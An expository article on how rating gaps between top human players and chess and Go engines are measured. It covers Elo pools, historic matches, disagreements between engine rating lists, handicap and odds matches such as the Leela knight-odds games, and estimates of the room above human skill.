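# The Rating Gap Between Top Humans and Engines in Chess and Go, and What It Shows About Room Above Human Skill

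## What a rating gap can measure

Chess and Go are two-player board games in which both sides see the whole position and chance plays no part. People have played Go for more than 2,500 years, and both games have long had professional players and a large literature of instruction. Computer programs called engines now beat the best of those players. IBM's Deep Blue won a match against world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo passed the top Go professionals about twenty years later. An engine chooses its moves by searching through possible continuations and evaluating the positions it reaches.

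Centuries of study might have brought the strongest human players close to perfect play, leaving engines little to gain, or might have left them far below it. The usual evidence that they were far below is the gap between human and engine ratings, so it matters what that gap measures.

### From results to a number

The rating system used in chess takes its name from the physicist Arpad Elo. Each player carries a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts the score in games between them, where a win counts one point, a draw half a point and a loss nothing. If the opponent's rating is d points above the player's own, then

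expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

Equal players have d = 0 and an expected score of one half each. Every 400 points of rating difference multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's by ten, so the ratio is 10 to 1 at 400 points and 100 to 1 at 800. The international chess federation, FIDE (2023), uses a printed table that differs slightly from the formula.

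| Rating gap | Weaker side, by the formula | Stronger side, by the formula | Stronger side, in FIDE's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 800 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

One point in 100 games is very little to base an estimate on, because the weaker player could earn it with a single win or two draws. By the rating formula, two draws and 98 losses imply a gap of about 800 points. One draw in 100 games implies about 920, and four draws about 680. If the weaker player loses every game, the formula gives no finite gap. In that case, FIDE's regulations call the difference "necessarily indeterminate" and list 800 as a notional figure. For the same reason, the developers of Stockfish, a free chess engine that wins most engine championships, describe rating it on the human scale as almost impossible. A person would have to play it long enough to collect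 at least a handful of draws and wins.

The scale also has no natural zero. After each game a player's rating moves by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant that FIDE sets at 10 for players who have reached 2400. With K at 10, a player gains 2.4 points by beating someone 200 points weaker and loses 2.6 by drawing. The expected score depends only on the difference between the two players' ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would change no prediction. The rating pool, the set of players whose games against each other produce the ratings, sets their overall level. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) describes an Elo rating as "only valid for the pool of players being considered".

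Human professionals are rated in one pool and engines in others. Stockfish 15.1 reached more than 4000 points on some engine lists, but subtracting a grandmaster's FIDE rating from that figure does not measure the gap between them, because hardly any games connect the two pools. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* put the number of notable human–computer games played under standard tournament conditions over forty years in the low hundreds, with at most a dozen for any major version of one machine. *Giraffe* (2015), a paper on a chess engine that taught itself, estimated that the best engines of the day would rate above 3200, but noted that there were too few officially rated games to connect the human and engine scales.

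When a champion and the newest engine haven't played each other, their rating gap can be estimated through a chain of other opponents. Suppose a champion scores 24 percent against an old engine, the old engine scores 24 percent against a newer one, and the newer one scores 24 percent against the newest. Each link is worth 200 points, so the total gap is 600, and the formula predicts that the champion would score about 3 percent against the newest engine. This prediction holds only if gaps add. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) proves that they need not, since in some elementary games Elo scores fail to recover the players' order of strength even when that order is perfectly clear. Whether gaps in chess add closely enough over many hundreds of points is an empirical question, and answering it would take games between champions and the newest engines.

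### Who wins, and how well they play

Even within a single pool, ratings are calculated from game results and don't directly measure the quality of the moves. In *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026) found a case where play seems to have improved while ratings barely moved. In 3.9 million classical games (at least 90 minutes a side) from 2015 to 2023, the share of draws rose from about 24 percent before the Covid interruption to about 28 percent after it. Stronger players draw more often, and after the interruption players rated 2000 drew about as often as players rated 2144 had before it.

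The most likely explanation is that nearly everyone improved. Stockfish 12, a large advance, was released for free in September 2020, so players at every level could prepare with it. Ben-Moshe and Genesove had no data on who used an engine, so its role remains an inference. Whatever the cause, if all players improve by the same amount, the differences between their ratings do not change. In Go, where almost no game ends in a draw, such an improvement might not affect the results at all.

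Draws also distort the scale at the top. The Stockfish developers give the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. They call it a convincing victory, but the winner scores only 58.5 percent, which the formula converts to a gap of about 60 points. Testers often start engine games from openings that already favour one side, to reduce draws and widen the gaps. The measured Elo difference between the same two programs therefore depends on the choice of openings.

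### Engines and perfect play

An engine searches by a simple rule called minimax. The program considers each of its own moves, each reply and so on to some depth, gives the position at the end of each line a numerical value, and works backwards on the assumption that each side picks its best move. The number of positions grows quickly with depth, since White has 20 legal moves at the start and a typical middlegame position offers 30 or 40. Even at millions of positions a second, a full search stalls at perhaps eight or ten half-moves. Engines therefore discard most branches early and extend a few important ones. Stockfish 15.1 considered about 1.5 moves per half-move at high depth. This selectivity lets it search much deeper, but it sometimes misses a short forced mate that an exhaustive search would have found.

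The values at the end of the lines come from the evaluation. For decades programmers wrote it by hand from concepts chess experts use, such as material, king safety and pawn structure. In August 2020 Stockfish added a small neural network trained on the evaluations of millions of positions, as its *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes. In test games the network beat the handcrafted evaluation by more than 80 Elo points with the same kind of search. Today Stockfish uses only networks to evaluate positions, and on the best hardware Stockfish 18 could examine over 500 million positions a second. Strong Go engines such as KataGo also combine search with a neural network, and KataGo estimates the final margin in points as well as the winner.

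Chess is a finite game, so every position is a win, a draw or a loss for the player to move if neither side makes a mistake from there on. This result is the position's minimax value, and an engine's evaluation is a guess about it. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) defines an error as a move that worsens the minimax value for the player who makes it, for example by turning a win into a draw. Perfect play has no such errors. A Stockfish evaluation of +1.0 means that Stockfish, playing against itself, would win from there about half the time, which does not correspond to any minimax value.

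Nobody can compute the minimax value of most chess positions. For positions with up to seven pieces, programmers have worked backwards from every possible ending and stored the exact results in databases called tablebases. Almost everyone in the field believes the starting position is a draw, but nobody has proved it. In Go, the minimax value is the number of points by which Black wins when both sides play perfectly, and it is also unknown on the full board.

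### Two senses of headroom

"Room above human play" can mean the distance in strength between the best humans and today's engines (measured headroom) or between the best humans and perfect play (total headroom). Measured headroom is a lower bound on total headroom, and the two would be equal only if engines made no errors.

Engines were still not playing perfectly as of September 2026, when Stockfish 19 came out. It gained up to 44 Elo points over version 18 and won more than three times as many game pairs as it lost. In a game pair, the two engines play the same opening twice, once with each colour. A perfect player always scores at least one point out of two, because it can win one of the games if the opening is winning for either side, and can at least draw both if it is not. Version 18 therefore made errors, as did version 19 in the pairs it lost.

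The Elo gap between engines and perfect play may depend more on how often games are drawn than on how many errors engines make. Regan explains this by supposing that an engine can draw a fixed share of its games against any opponent. If the share is half, the engine scores at least 25 percent, so no opponent can be rated more than about 190 points above it. If the share is 95 percent, the draw rate that *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (2026) gives for top engines, the cap falls to about 17 points. Regan expects the ceiling to be higher in Go, where games run to over a hundred moves a side and a tiny margin separates winning from losing.

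Players that are perfect in the minimax sense can have different ratings. In a drawn position, a perfect player may choose any move that keeps the draw. One that chose moves that are easy to answer would score far worse against people than one that chose difficult ones. The total room above human skill, in rating points, therefore also depends on which perfect player is used as the reference.

On small boards, a rating gap can measure the distance to perfect play. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) used Hex, a game of connecting opposite sides of a board, because a program called MoHex plays it perfectly on boards up to 9×9. The study set perfect play at zero Elo and measured how far below it each of its own programs was. Chess and full-board Go have no perfect player to use as a reference.

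### Odds, komi and handicap stones

Long before ratings, players measured differences in strength by handicap. In chess the handicap is called odds, and the stronger side starts without a pawn or a piece, or with less time on the clock. As a rule of thumb, a knight or bishop is worth about three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, masters gave odds to lure amateurs into playing for money, and people graded an amateur as a "rook player" or a "pawn and move player" after the odds he needed.

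When one side scores 99 percent, almost every game adds little information about the rating gap. The right odds bring the score closer to 50 percent, so each result is more informative. But the gap is then measured in odds, which do not convert cleanly into Elo. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman estimated in 2008 that a knight makes up for around 1,000 rating points when the receiver is of international-master strength, about 600 when a player rated 2400 gives it to one rated 1800, and perhaps 50 among eight-year-olds, who often lose pieces by accident.

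Go allows a finer measure of the gap between two players. They take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins by some number of points. Black moves first, which is an advantage, so in an even game White receives compensation called komi, usually 6.5 points in Japan and Korea and 7.5 in China. The half point rules out ties. When the players are unequal, the weaker one takes Black and places extra stones, called handicap stones, before White's first move. Among amateurs, one handicap stone corresponds to one rank.

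The Go blogger antti (2020) argues in *Table* that a move at the start of the game is worth twice the komi. Suppose Black passes on the first move of an even game with a komi of 6.5. White now moves first, so for the game to be fair Black must receive 6.5 points instead of giving them, a difference of 13. In a two-stone game, Black gains 6.5 points by paying no komi and 13 from the extra move, for a total of 19.5. When antti looked for the komi at which KataGo evaluated the game as even, the result was 21.5 points for two stones and 122.5 for nine. Engine evaluations are less reliable for such lopsided positions than for even ones, and antti checked the nine-stone figure with only a few games.

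### Other ways to see the gap

Handicap matches can create a real contest between an engine and a person, whereas a rating list may compare the two without their ever having played each other. These matches express the gap in terms a player can picture, such as a missing knight in chess or two extra stones in Go. The estimate still depends on results and on how well each side copes with an unusual starting position.

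Grading the moves themselves makes it possible to compare players who have no common opponent. An engine calculates how much each move loses compared with the engine's preferred move, in hundredths of a pawn, a measure that *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess* (2026) calls centipawn loss. The mean loss per move is a player's average error. Regan converts the pattern of a player's choices into an intrinsic performance rating, a rating inferred from moves alone, which can put champions of different centuries on one scale and would detect an improvement shared by all players. But Regan concedes that this rating really measures similarity to the grading engine, and Anderson and colleagues avoid grading with engines because an engine may mark down a move that leads to the same result. Tablebases avoid this problem, but they cover only positions with a few pieces left.

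Games between engines give evidence about the total room above human skill, because a strong engine that loses from a fair position has made errors that no person was able to exploit. Looking for positions that engines misplay and people handle well would test whether engines are better in every kind of position, which a single rating per player cannot show. Theorems in complexity theory cover chess and Go on boards of any size and concern how hard perfect play is to compute, regardless of who is playing.

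## Engine ratings and the champions they passed

The first complete chess program, which a team at IBM wrote around 1957, played roughly like a beginner. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) puts it at about 800 Elo, a figure taken from an unsourced graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1977 the program Chess 4.6 beat the grandmaster Michael Stean in a blitz game, and by the late 1980s programs were beating strong players in slower games too.

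The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) kept the longest-running engine rating list, based on games its members ran between programs at tournament speed on ordinary hardware. The top program was rated 1631 at the end of 1984, 2138 at the end of 1990 and 2418 at the end of 1997. Kasparov's FIDE rating in 1997 was about 2800, so if the two scales were comparable, the best program a person could buy was still about 400 points behind him. Deep Blue, which beat him that year, ran on custom hardware and never appeared on the list.

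### Matches on even terms

Leading players met engines in serious matches without a handicap for about ten years.

| Year | Player | Engine | Player's score | Engine's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Garry Kasparov | Deep Blue | 4 | 2 |
| 1997 | Garry Kasparov | Deep Blue | 2½ | 3½ |
| 2002 | Vladimir Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 4 | 4 |
| 2003 | Garry Kasparov | Deep Junior | 3 | 3 |
| 2003 | Garry Kasparov | X3D Fritz | 2 | 2 |
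| 2005 | Michael Adams | Hydra | ½ | 5½ |
| 2006 | Vladimir Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 2 | 4 |

Deep Blue's famous 1997 win over Kasparov is a weak measure of the rating gap between them. The 3½–2½ score converts to a lead of about 58 rating points, and the lead would have been zero if Kasparov had drawn one of the games he lost. AI Impacts therefore does not conclude that Deep Blue had the higher rating. Its *Historic trends in chess AI* also recounts Kasparov's suspicion that human players had intervened in the second game.

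In 2002 and 2003 the champions could only draw with programs that ran on commercially available computers. In 2006 Kramnik, then world champion, lost 4–2 to a newer version of Deep Fritz, overlooking a mate in one in one of the games. That score corresponds to a rating gap of about 120 points. Kramnik was rated around 2750, so Deep Fritz performed at about 2870 over those six games. No world champion has since played a major match against an engine on even terms.

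Engines kept playing humans in tournaments a little longer. In August 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, scored 9½ out of 10 against human opponents in Buenos Aires. In Morales's forum discussion *REAL ENGINES ELO COMPARED TO HUMANS?* (2021), Kaufman gives its performance rating as 2938. Other accounts give 2898. The 40-point difference is about the same as the gap between the rating formula and FIDE's printed table at a 95 percent score. Kaufman adds that scoring half a point less would have lowered the rating by about 125 points, so the figure is rough.

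### When the numbers crossed

SSDF rated the engine Rybka 1.2 at 2902 in 2006. The highest FIDE rating anyone had reached was Kasparov's 2851. AI Impacts dates engines passing the best humans to 2006, which means they took about 49 years to get there from beginner level.

The date when engines passed Kasparov's record depends on a correction to the SSDF list, though. SSDF set the level of its list using games between computers and people, and repeatedly found it too high. The Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* records cuts totaling roughly 180 points between 1985 and 1989, and a 100-point cut in 2000. Shortly before the 2000 cut, Laight (1999) asked on a forum, in *Chess Tiger*, whether a program rated 2696 on the SSDF list could really be that good, since only eleven people had a higher FIDE rating. Without the 2000 cut, SSDF's leader at the end of 2002 would have been rated 2859, and engines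 would have passed Kasparov's record four years earlier. The drawn matches of 2002 and 2003 fit either date.

After 2006 engine ratings kept climbing, while the top human rating rose and then fell. SSDF's top rating reached 3238 in 2008 and 3573 in 2020, an average gain of 54 points a year since 1984. SSDF closed its list at the end of 2023. Magnus Carlsen raised the human record to 2882 in 2014, and AI Impacts thinks engines probably helped, since top players learn from them. He is still first on the latest FIDE list, but ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) puts him at 2804 in December 2026, his lowest since November 2010, with Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura 12 points behind. Today's best human rating is lower than Kasparov's at the end of the 1990s.

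Stockfish 19 is the latest major Stockfish release. In tests at 30 minutes a side, Pohl (2026), in *VLTC Stockfish testing (vs. latest Stockfish release)*, placed it 30 points above Stockfish 18 and 94 above Stockfish 16, which came out in 2023. Some engines of only 4,096 bytes now have ratings above 3100, according to Chessdom's *New record*, a report on the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC).

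### Go, from Lee Sedol to KataGo

Go programs passed the human champions later than chess engines did, and much faster. In October 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, 4–1 in Seoul. Around New Year 2017 an improved version won all 60 of its fast online games against leading professionals. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0, and DeepMind retired it from competition.

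Later that year DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing itself, without human games. After three days of training it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. If the true rating gap had been 600 points, such a sweep would have happened less than one time in twenty. In its paper, DeepMind rated the version that beat Lee at 3739 and a larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, at 5185.

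Only ten games, nine of them won by AlphaGo, connect this scale to human players. They come from the matches with Fan and Lee, which DeepMind included because ratings calculated from the programs' games alone were unrealistically high. Without Lee's single win, the formula would give an infinite rating gap for his match. The actual score of 4–1 converts to a gap of about 240 points. All ratings above 3739 come from games between programs.

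KataGo, first released in 2019, is the strongest Go engine available for download. Its developers rate its networks by playing them against one another, on a scale where an untrained network is near zero and recent networks are above 13,000. The ratings help the developers check whether training is still working, but they can't be compared with professionals' ratings because no games connect the two scales.

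The site goratings.org, a common reference for human players, rates Go professionals from their game results. In June 2019 the Korean player Shin Jinseo, aged 19, reached 3681 there, the highest rating any person had recorded. Ke Jie and Park Junghwan had never exceeded 3665. But *Shin Jinseo* (2019), a discussion on a Go forum, reports that since 2016 he had one win and six losses against Ke, and four wins and seven losses against Park. He also had no international title. His record rating did not mean that he beat his closest rivals, even within one pool of people who play each other constantly. Shin later passed 3800 on the site and became the dominant player of his time.

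AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5185 and the best human rating of 2019, 3681, come from separate pools, so the difference of about 1,500 points does not measure the gap in skill. Games without a handicap have not provided a measure since then either. In a 2026 match, the human side started with two handicap stones.

### The same engine on different lists

Chess engines are usually said to be rated 800 points or more above the best human, but the gap depends on the rating list. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives results from the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), a volunteer project that covers ordinary chess and some variants. Fischer random chess shuffles the starting order of the pieces behind the pawns. Chess324 keeps kings and rooks on their usual squares and shuffles the other pieces separately for White and Black, which gives 324 starting positions.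 Other figures come from CCRL (2026)'s blitz list, from Pohl, from the TCEC ratings that Chessdom reported in spring 2025, and from the Computer Chess Index (2026), which rates each Stockfish release at three speeds.

| List | Stockfish version | Rating | Minus Carlsen's 2804 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCRL, Fischer random (Banks) | 18 | 4093 | 1289 |
| Pohl, 30 minutes a side | 18 | 3875 | 1071 |
| CCRL, Chess324 (Banks) | 18 | 3829 | 1025 |
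| CCRL, blitz | 17.1 | 3792 | 988 |
| TCEC (Chessdom) | spring 2025 | 3707 | 903 |
| Computer Chess Index, about 2½ minutes a side | 18 | 3665 | 861 |
| Computer Chess Index, 8 seconds a side | 18 | 3553 | 749 |

The values in the last column range from 749 to 1289, although the engine hardly changes. Much of this spread arises because each list's overall level is arbitrary. The two CCRL variant lists have many engines in common and show similar gaps between them, but their overall levels differ by hundreds of points. Stockfish 18 is rated 264 points higher in Fischer random than in Chess324, yet its lead over Dragon 3.3, a strong commercial engine, is 95 points on both lists, and its lead over Renegade 1.3.0 is 116 points on one and 121 on the other.

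Even the order of the top engines is uncertain. The engine Reckless was eight points ahead of Stockfish 18 in Fischer random in September, with an error margin of eight or nine points on each rating, but seven points behind it in Chess324. Stockfish 18 had 4103 points in Fischer random in Banks's *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (14th March)*, and its rating fell by ten points over the following months although the program had not changed. Banks advises readers to consult other lists as well.

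Pohl has given up comparing engine ratings with human ones. He writes that there are "no human or 'realistic' Elo numbers in enginechess" and calls his unit Celo, for computer Elo. He fixes Stockfish 19 at 3905 and rates other engines relative to it. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the engine Crafty, made the same point in Laight's discussion in 1999, saying that if monkeys played chess only against other monkeys, some could easily have ratings above 2800.

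### The link between the pools

SSDF once tied its list to human play. According to its explanation, which Laight copied into the forum, its members played several hundred games between computers and people in serious tournaments and set the level of the list from the results. Meaningful games against people were already getting harder to arrange as the programs improved, according to the same text. After the correction of 2000, SSDF relied on games between engines. CCRL and a similar project, the Chess Engines Grand Tournament (CEGT), started in 2005, shortly before the even matches ended.

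The remaining way to compare top humans with a modern engine is through an old engine that played people. The modern engine's lead over the old one then comes from an engine rating list. Forum members have collected figures that allow at least three such comparisons, and the results disagree.

Kaufman provides the best basis for converting engine ratings to the FIDE scale. He was closely involved with Rybka when it played several matches against grandmasters, some of them at ordinary chess with the grandmaster always taking White and having more time. After correcting for those conditions, he concluded that Rybka 2.3.2a performed somewhat over 2900 on the FIDE scale at a classical time control. CCRL's slower list rated it 2961 on one processor thread and 3017 on four, which he judged about 50 points too high. Stockfish 17.1 is rated about 3600 on that list. Subtracting the same 50 points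 gives 3550, about 750 above Carlsen.

An estimate based on Pocket Fritz 4 is larger. Pocket Fritz 4 used the engine HIARCS 13.1, which CEGT rated 828 points below Stockfish 13. Adding that gap to the 2938 from Buenos Aires gives 3766 for the 2021 Stockfish, 960 above Carlsen today. The total should be higher, because the phone was about twenty times slower than one forum member's notebook and HIARCS would have played better on a normal computer.

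The largest estimate comes from Rebel Century, which drew a four-game match at classical speed with Loek van Wely in 2001. Its programmer, Ed Schröder, described the match in Kaufman's discussion *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?* (2020). Van Wely was tenth in the world with a rating of 2714, so the draw gave the engine a performance rating of 2714. CCRL's blitz list rates Rebel Century at 2501 and Stockfish 17.1 at 3792. Adding the difference of 1,291 to 2714 puts Stockfish at about 4000, or 1,200 above Carlsen.

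The estimate of 750 is probably the best of the three, since four games against van Wely and ten in Buenos Aires are too few to be strong evidence, although it depends on Kaufman's own judgement about time and colour. The skill that a given human rating represents may also have changed. Kaufman doubts that an engine from 1990 would do nearly as well against people now, because players know more about chess and about playing engines. But in his notes at the University at Buffalo, Regan found that ratings at the top of the list were "remarkably stable" from the late 1970s to about 2015.

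### Whether the gaps add up

All three chains assume that rating gaps add up, a property called transitivity. John Kominek, a hobbyist engine tester, found a clear case where they don't and described it in De Billoëz's discussion *Real engine ELO* (2026). He had engines play one another with a fixed number of positions to examine per move, up to about 260,000. Above that number, each version of Stockfish played only copies of itself with higher or lower limits. On the resulting scale, Stockfish 10 and 11 rose past 4000, while the much stronger Stockfish 12 to 15.1 levelled off near 3600.

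Kominek's chain wrongly put Stockfish 10 above Stockfish 11. When he matched them directly at about 540 million positions a move, Stockfish 11 won 123 games and lost 50, with 475 draws, a lead of about 39 rating points. The older versions kept exploiting mistakes by weaker copies of themselves, so each link in their chains showed a large rating gap. A chain from Kasparov's generation to Stockfish 19 is built the same way, with links that run only through engines.

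Tomic (2000), in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, argued that rating gaps measured in games between engines are generally too large. He pointed out that engines have the same strengths (short tactics, opening books, endgame databases) and the same weaknesses. When two players differ in only one respect, he reasoned, the better one wins more consistently than a person with the same overall advantage would. He proposed replacing the 400 in the rating formula with a number between 200 and 300 for games between engines, which would reduce an 800-point gap to between 400 and 600 points.

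Rebel Century had a performance rating of 2714 against van Wely, but in 2020 CCRL rated it 2543 and CEGT rated it 2379, which suggests that the engine lists' ratings may be too low for weaker engines. Kaufman found that the two lists agreed near 3500 but differed by 200 to 250 points for engines of strong amateur level, which he blamed on the different statistical programs the testers use. The rating gap between an amateur-level engine and Stockfish therefore varies by 200 points or more depending on the software used to calculate it.

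Engine ratings are also more spread out on engine lists than on sites where engines and people both play. The Computer Chess Index ran engines as bots on the free chess site Lichess and fitted a rule that a Lichess rating is about the index rating divided by 1.8225, plus 987. By that rule, 100 points on the index correspond to about 55 on Lichess, and Stockfish 18 falls from 3665 to about 3000. *Lichess Blitz rating to FIDE rating* (Kaufman, 2022) mentions an engine rated 1009 on CCRL's blitz list and, according to its download page, 2050 on Lichess. In the same discussion, another forum member reported that the engine Zahak was rated 3270 on CCRL and about 2400 on Lichess. The two engines are 2,261 points apart on CCRL and about 350 apart on Lichess. Kaufman suspected that Lichess bots mostly play other bots, so their ratings may not be a clean measure on the human scale either.

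Direct games between engines with very different ratings are rarer, but one player has run informal tests. Peter Berger, in De Billoëz's discussion, says that he sometimes plays the latest Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero against Crafty at a classical time control from the normal starting position, and that Crafty always gets a draw within about ten games. On CCRL's blitz list, Crafty 25.3 is 819 points below Stockfish 17.1, a gap at which the Elo formula predicts one draw in 56 games. One draw in ten games would mean a gap of about 510 points.

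### Short games and long games

Berger's games were slow and CCRL's were fast, which accounts for part of the difference. Both engines make fewer mistakes when they have more time, so the stronger one has fewer to exploit. The Computer Chess Index shows this effect in a single engine family.

| Stockfish version | Released | 8 seconds a side | 1 minute | 2 minutes 24 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
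| 8 | November 2016 | 3032 | 3279 | 3309 |
| 11 | January 2020 | 3158 | 3383 | 3440 |
| 12 | September 2020 | 3326 | 3488 | 3530 |
| 18 | January 2026 | 3553 | 3627 | 3665 |
| Gain from 8 to 18 | | 521 | 348 | 356 |

Stockfish's measured gain over nine years is 521 points in the fastest games and about 350 in the other two columns. The gain from version 11 to version 12, which introduced the neural network, shrinks from 168 points to 105 and then 90 as the games get longer. Most of the decrease in both gains occurs between eight seconds and a minute. Even the longest of these games are far shorter than the classical games behind Carlsen's 2804 rating.

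Testers can undo the compression by starting games from openings that favour one side. Pohl uses openings that strongly favour White, and in his latest set of 27,000 games White won 9,835 and Black won 40. Although his games last 30 minutes a side, he measures a gap of 64 points between Stockfish 16 and Stockfish 18, compared with 44 in the Computer Chess Index's longest games.

### What the lists establish

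Engines still rank above people despite all of these doubts. If Tomic's strongest correction is right, Stockfish 17.1 is about 300 points above Rybka, half the 600 that CCRL shows. Rybka was about 100 points above today's Carlsen on Kaufman's estimate. Even on these assumptions, which favour the human side, Stockfish leads Carlsen by about 400 points, and he would score 9 percent against it. The measured room above human skill in chess is therefore between 400 and 1,200 points, with most of the uncertainty coming from the links between rating scales.

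Games without a handicap could narrow that range only at its lower end. At a gap of 400 points, a champion would score nearly two points on average in a 20-game match, so a 20–0 loss would be evidence against a gap that small. At 750 points, the champion could expect one draw in 38 games, and at 1,200 points, one in 500. Matches are too short in practice to distinguish between those two gaps.

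## Chess matches in which the engine gives up material

When the engine gives up material, even a short match against a person can be informative. Thirty games with a near-even score are enough to locate the break-even point, where the two sides score equally, to within about 120 rating points either way.

### Komodo and the first Leela match

Joel Benjamin, a former US champion, played odds matches against Rybka in 2007 and 2008 and against Komodo, an engine Kaufman worked on, in 2017. Kaufman recalled in March 2025 that a decade earlier Komodo was about level with average grandmasters when it gave them a knight in blitz. In classical games it could barely give a knight to players rated 2100. A later version, Komodo Dragon, played three knight-odds matches against grandmasters with 15 minutes a side plus 10 seconds a move (15+10). It won three games, drew eight and lost ten. *Fine-Tuning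 Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) calls that the best an engine had done in official matches at that speed.

Later odds matches used Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built around a neural network. Its volunteers put a knight-odds bot on Lichess, and on 30 March 2024 the bot played ten games against David Navara, a Czech grandmaster rated 2688. Navara won six, drew two and lost two. According to Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster who commentated on the match, Navara prepared by playing through more than 250 games by hand and settled on a few simple rules, including keeping his king safe, exchanging queens and watching the clock (*GM David Navara*, Sadler, 2024).

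Navara shortened the time control during the match to give the engine better chances, and his results got worse. He won both games at 5+3, then scored 4½ out of 6 at 3+2 and half a point out of 2 at 3+1. In the game he lost at 3+2, his position was still winning when he began to run out of time.

### Playing for mistakes

Minimax search works badly for a side that starts a knight down. Every line loses against perfect replies, so the search gives little preference to moves that set difficult problems. An ordinary engine may exchange pieces until it reaches a simple endgame that any master can win.

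Contempt is a setting that makes the engine evaluate positions as if it were much stronger than its opponent. The engine then values complicated positions, in which a weaker player may go wrong, more highly than simple ones. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* lists a contempt of 450 rating points among the early bots' settings. The bot that Navara beat used contempt with an ordinary Leela network.

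During 2024 the volunteers began training networks for odds play. They had Leela play a piece down against a second network trained on human games to imitate people. The two never swapped colours, so the new network learned odds play for one side and human play for the other. Kaufman reports in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that each network trained on 100,000 to 500,000 games. That was enough because training started from a strong existing network. Starting from scratch would have taken millions.

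In February 2025 the developers added a technique called search contempt. An ordinary search refines its prediction of the opponent's reply until it finds the best one, which makes every trap look useless. Search contempt keeps the prediction at a human-like level, so traps that rely on mistakes a person might make can still look worthwhile. However, Kolby McGowan, one of the developers, wrote in the same discussion that a long enough search still finds the refutations of the engine's tricks, and the engine then stops trying them.

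The resulting style looks odd. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* shows a knight retreating to avoid an exchange, although the retreat makes Leela's position objectively worse, and a series of pawn formations that few people have ever played. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025), Kaufman explains that the side with less material should avoid exchanges because being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4. In the team's tests against bots that imitate human play, the odds bots did far better than any normal engine. Kaufman expects a smaller advantage against traditional engines, and disagrees with a forum member who thought the bots' style would probably fail against other engines.

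A start without a knight is almost certainly lost for the engine, though nobody has proved it, so every half point Leela scores requires a human error that changes the result under perfect play. In Whittington's discussion *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026), Laight writes that even with the larger handicap of queen for knight, the bots cannot win or draw without a human blunder. An odds score measures how often people go wrong under the pressure the engine creates. It shows little about how close the engine is to perfect play, since a perfect player that chose at random when every move loses would score much worse than Leela does.

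### Grandmasters a knight or a rook ahead

Aleksandr Lenderman, an American grandmaster, was one of the first to play the specialised network. In 18 unofficial games at 15+10, he won two, drew two and lost 14. According to Kaufman, he started playing too fast after about ten games, so the result probably overstates the bot's strength.

Awonder Liang's match in December 2024 gives a better comparison, because his rating of 2687 was one point below Navara's. Before that match, no player had an even score against the bot at any speed, though an anonymous Israeli grandmaster had come close with 4½–5½ at 20+5, according to the forum discussion *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024). Liang won one game, drew seven and lost six. He lost six of the ten games at 3+2 and none of the four slower games.

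At 3+2, Navara scored 75 percent against Leela, and Liang scored 20 percent nine months later. By the rating formula, Leela played about 190 points below Navara and about 240 above Liang, an improvement of about 430 points. Sixteen games are too few to measure the gain precisely, but Leela clearly improved. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) attributes the improvement to the specialised network.

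After that, the very best players did no better in blitz. The table gives each match from the human side.

| Date | Player | Odds | Time control | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | Knight | 5+3 to 3+1 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | Knight | 15+10 | 2 | 2 | 14 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | Knight | Rapid and 3+2 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Knight | 60+30 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
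| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | Knight | 3+2 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | 3+2 | 1 | 2 | 13 |
| June 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3+2 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| July 2025 | Jaan Ehlvest | Queen | 3+0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Caruana was second in the world when he lost 8½–½. Nakamura planned to play only three games in May, but kept going in search of a second win, didn't get one, and lost 14–2. His score of 12.5 percent was unusually good. Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, reports that players from the world's top 50 had scored 4 percent in 80 games against the same version, without a win. A 4 percent score corresponds to a rating gap of about 550 points, so in three-minute games the world's best players are much weaker than the engine even with an extra knight.

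Kaufman thought that 10+5 would suit Nakamura at knight odds and that rook odds would make a fair match at 3+2. Nakamura played at rook odds at the end of June and lost 9½–4½, although he had White, which the side giving odds normally plays, in eight of the 14 games. The bot had also moved to a faster graphics card between the two matches, which Kaufman thinks helped only a little. By the formula, moving from knight to rook odds was worth about 210 points to Nakamura. He had expected it to make more of a difference.

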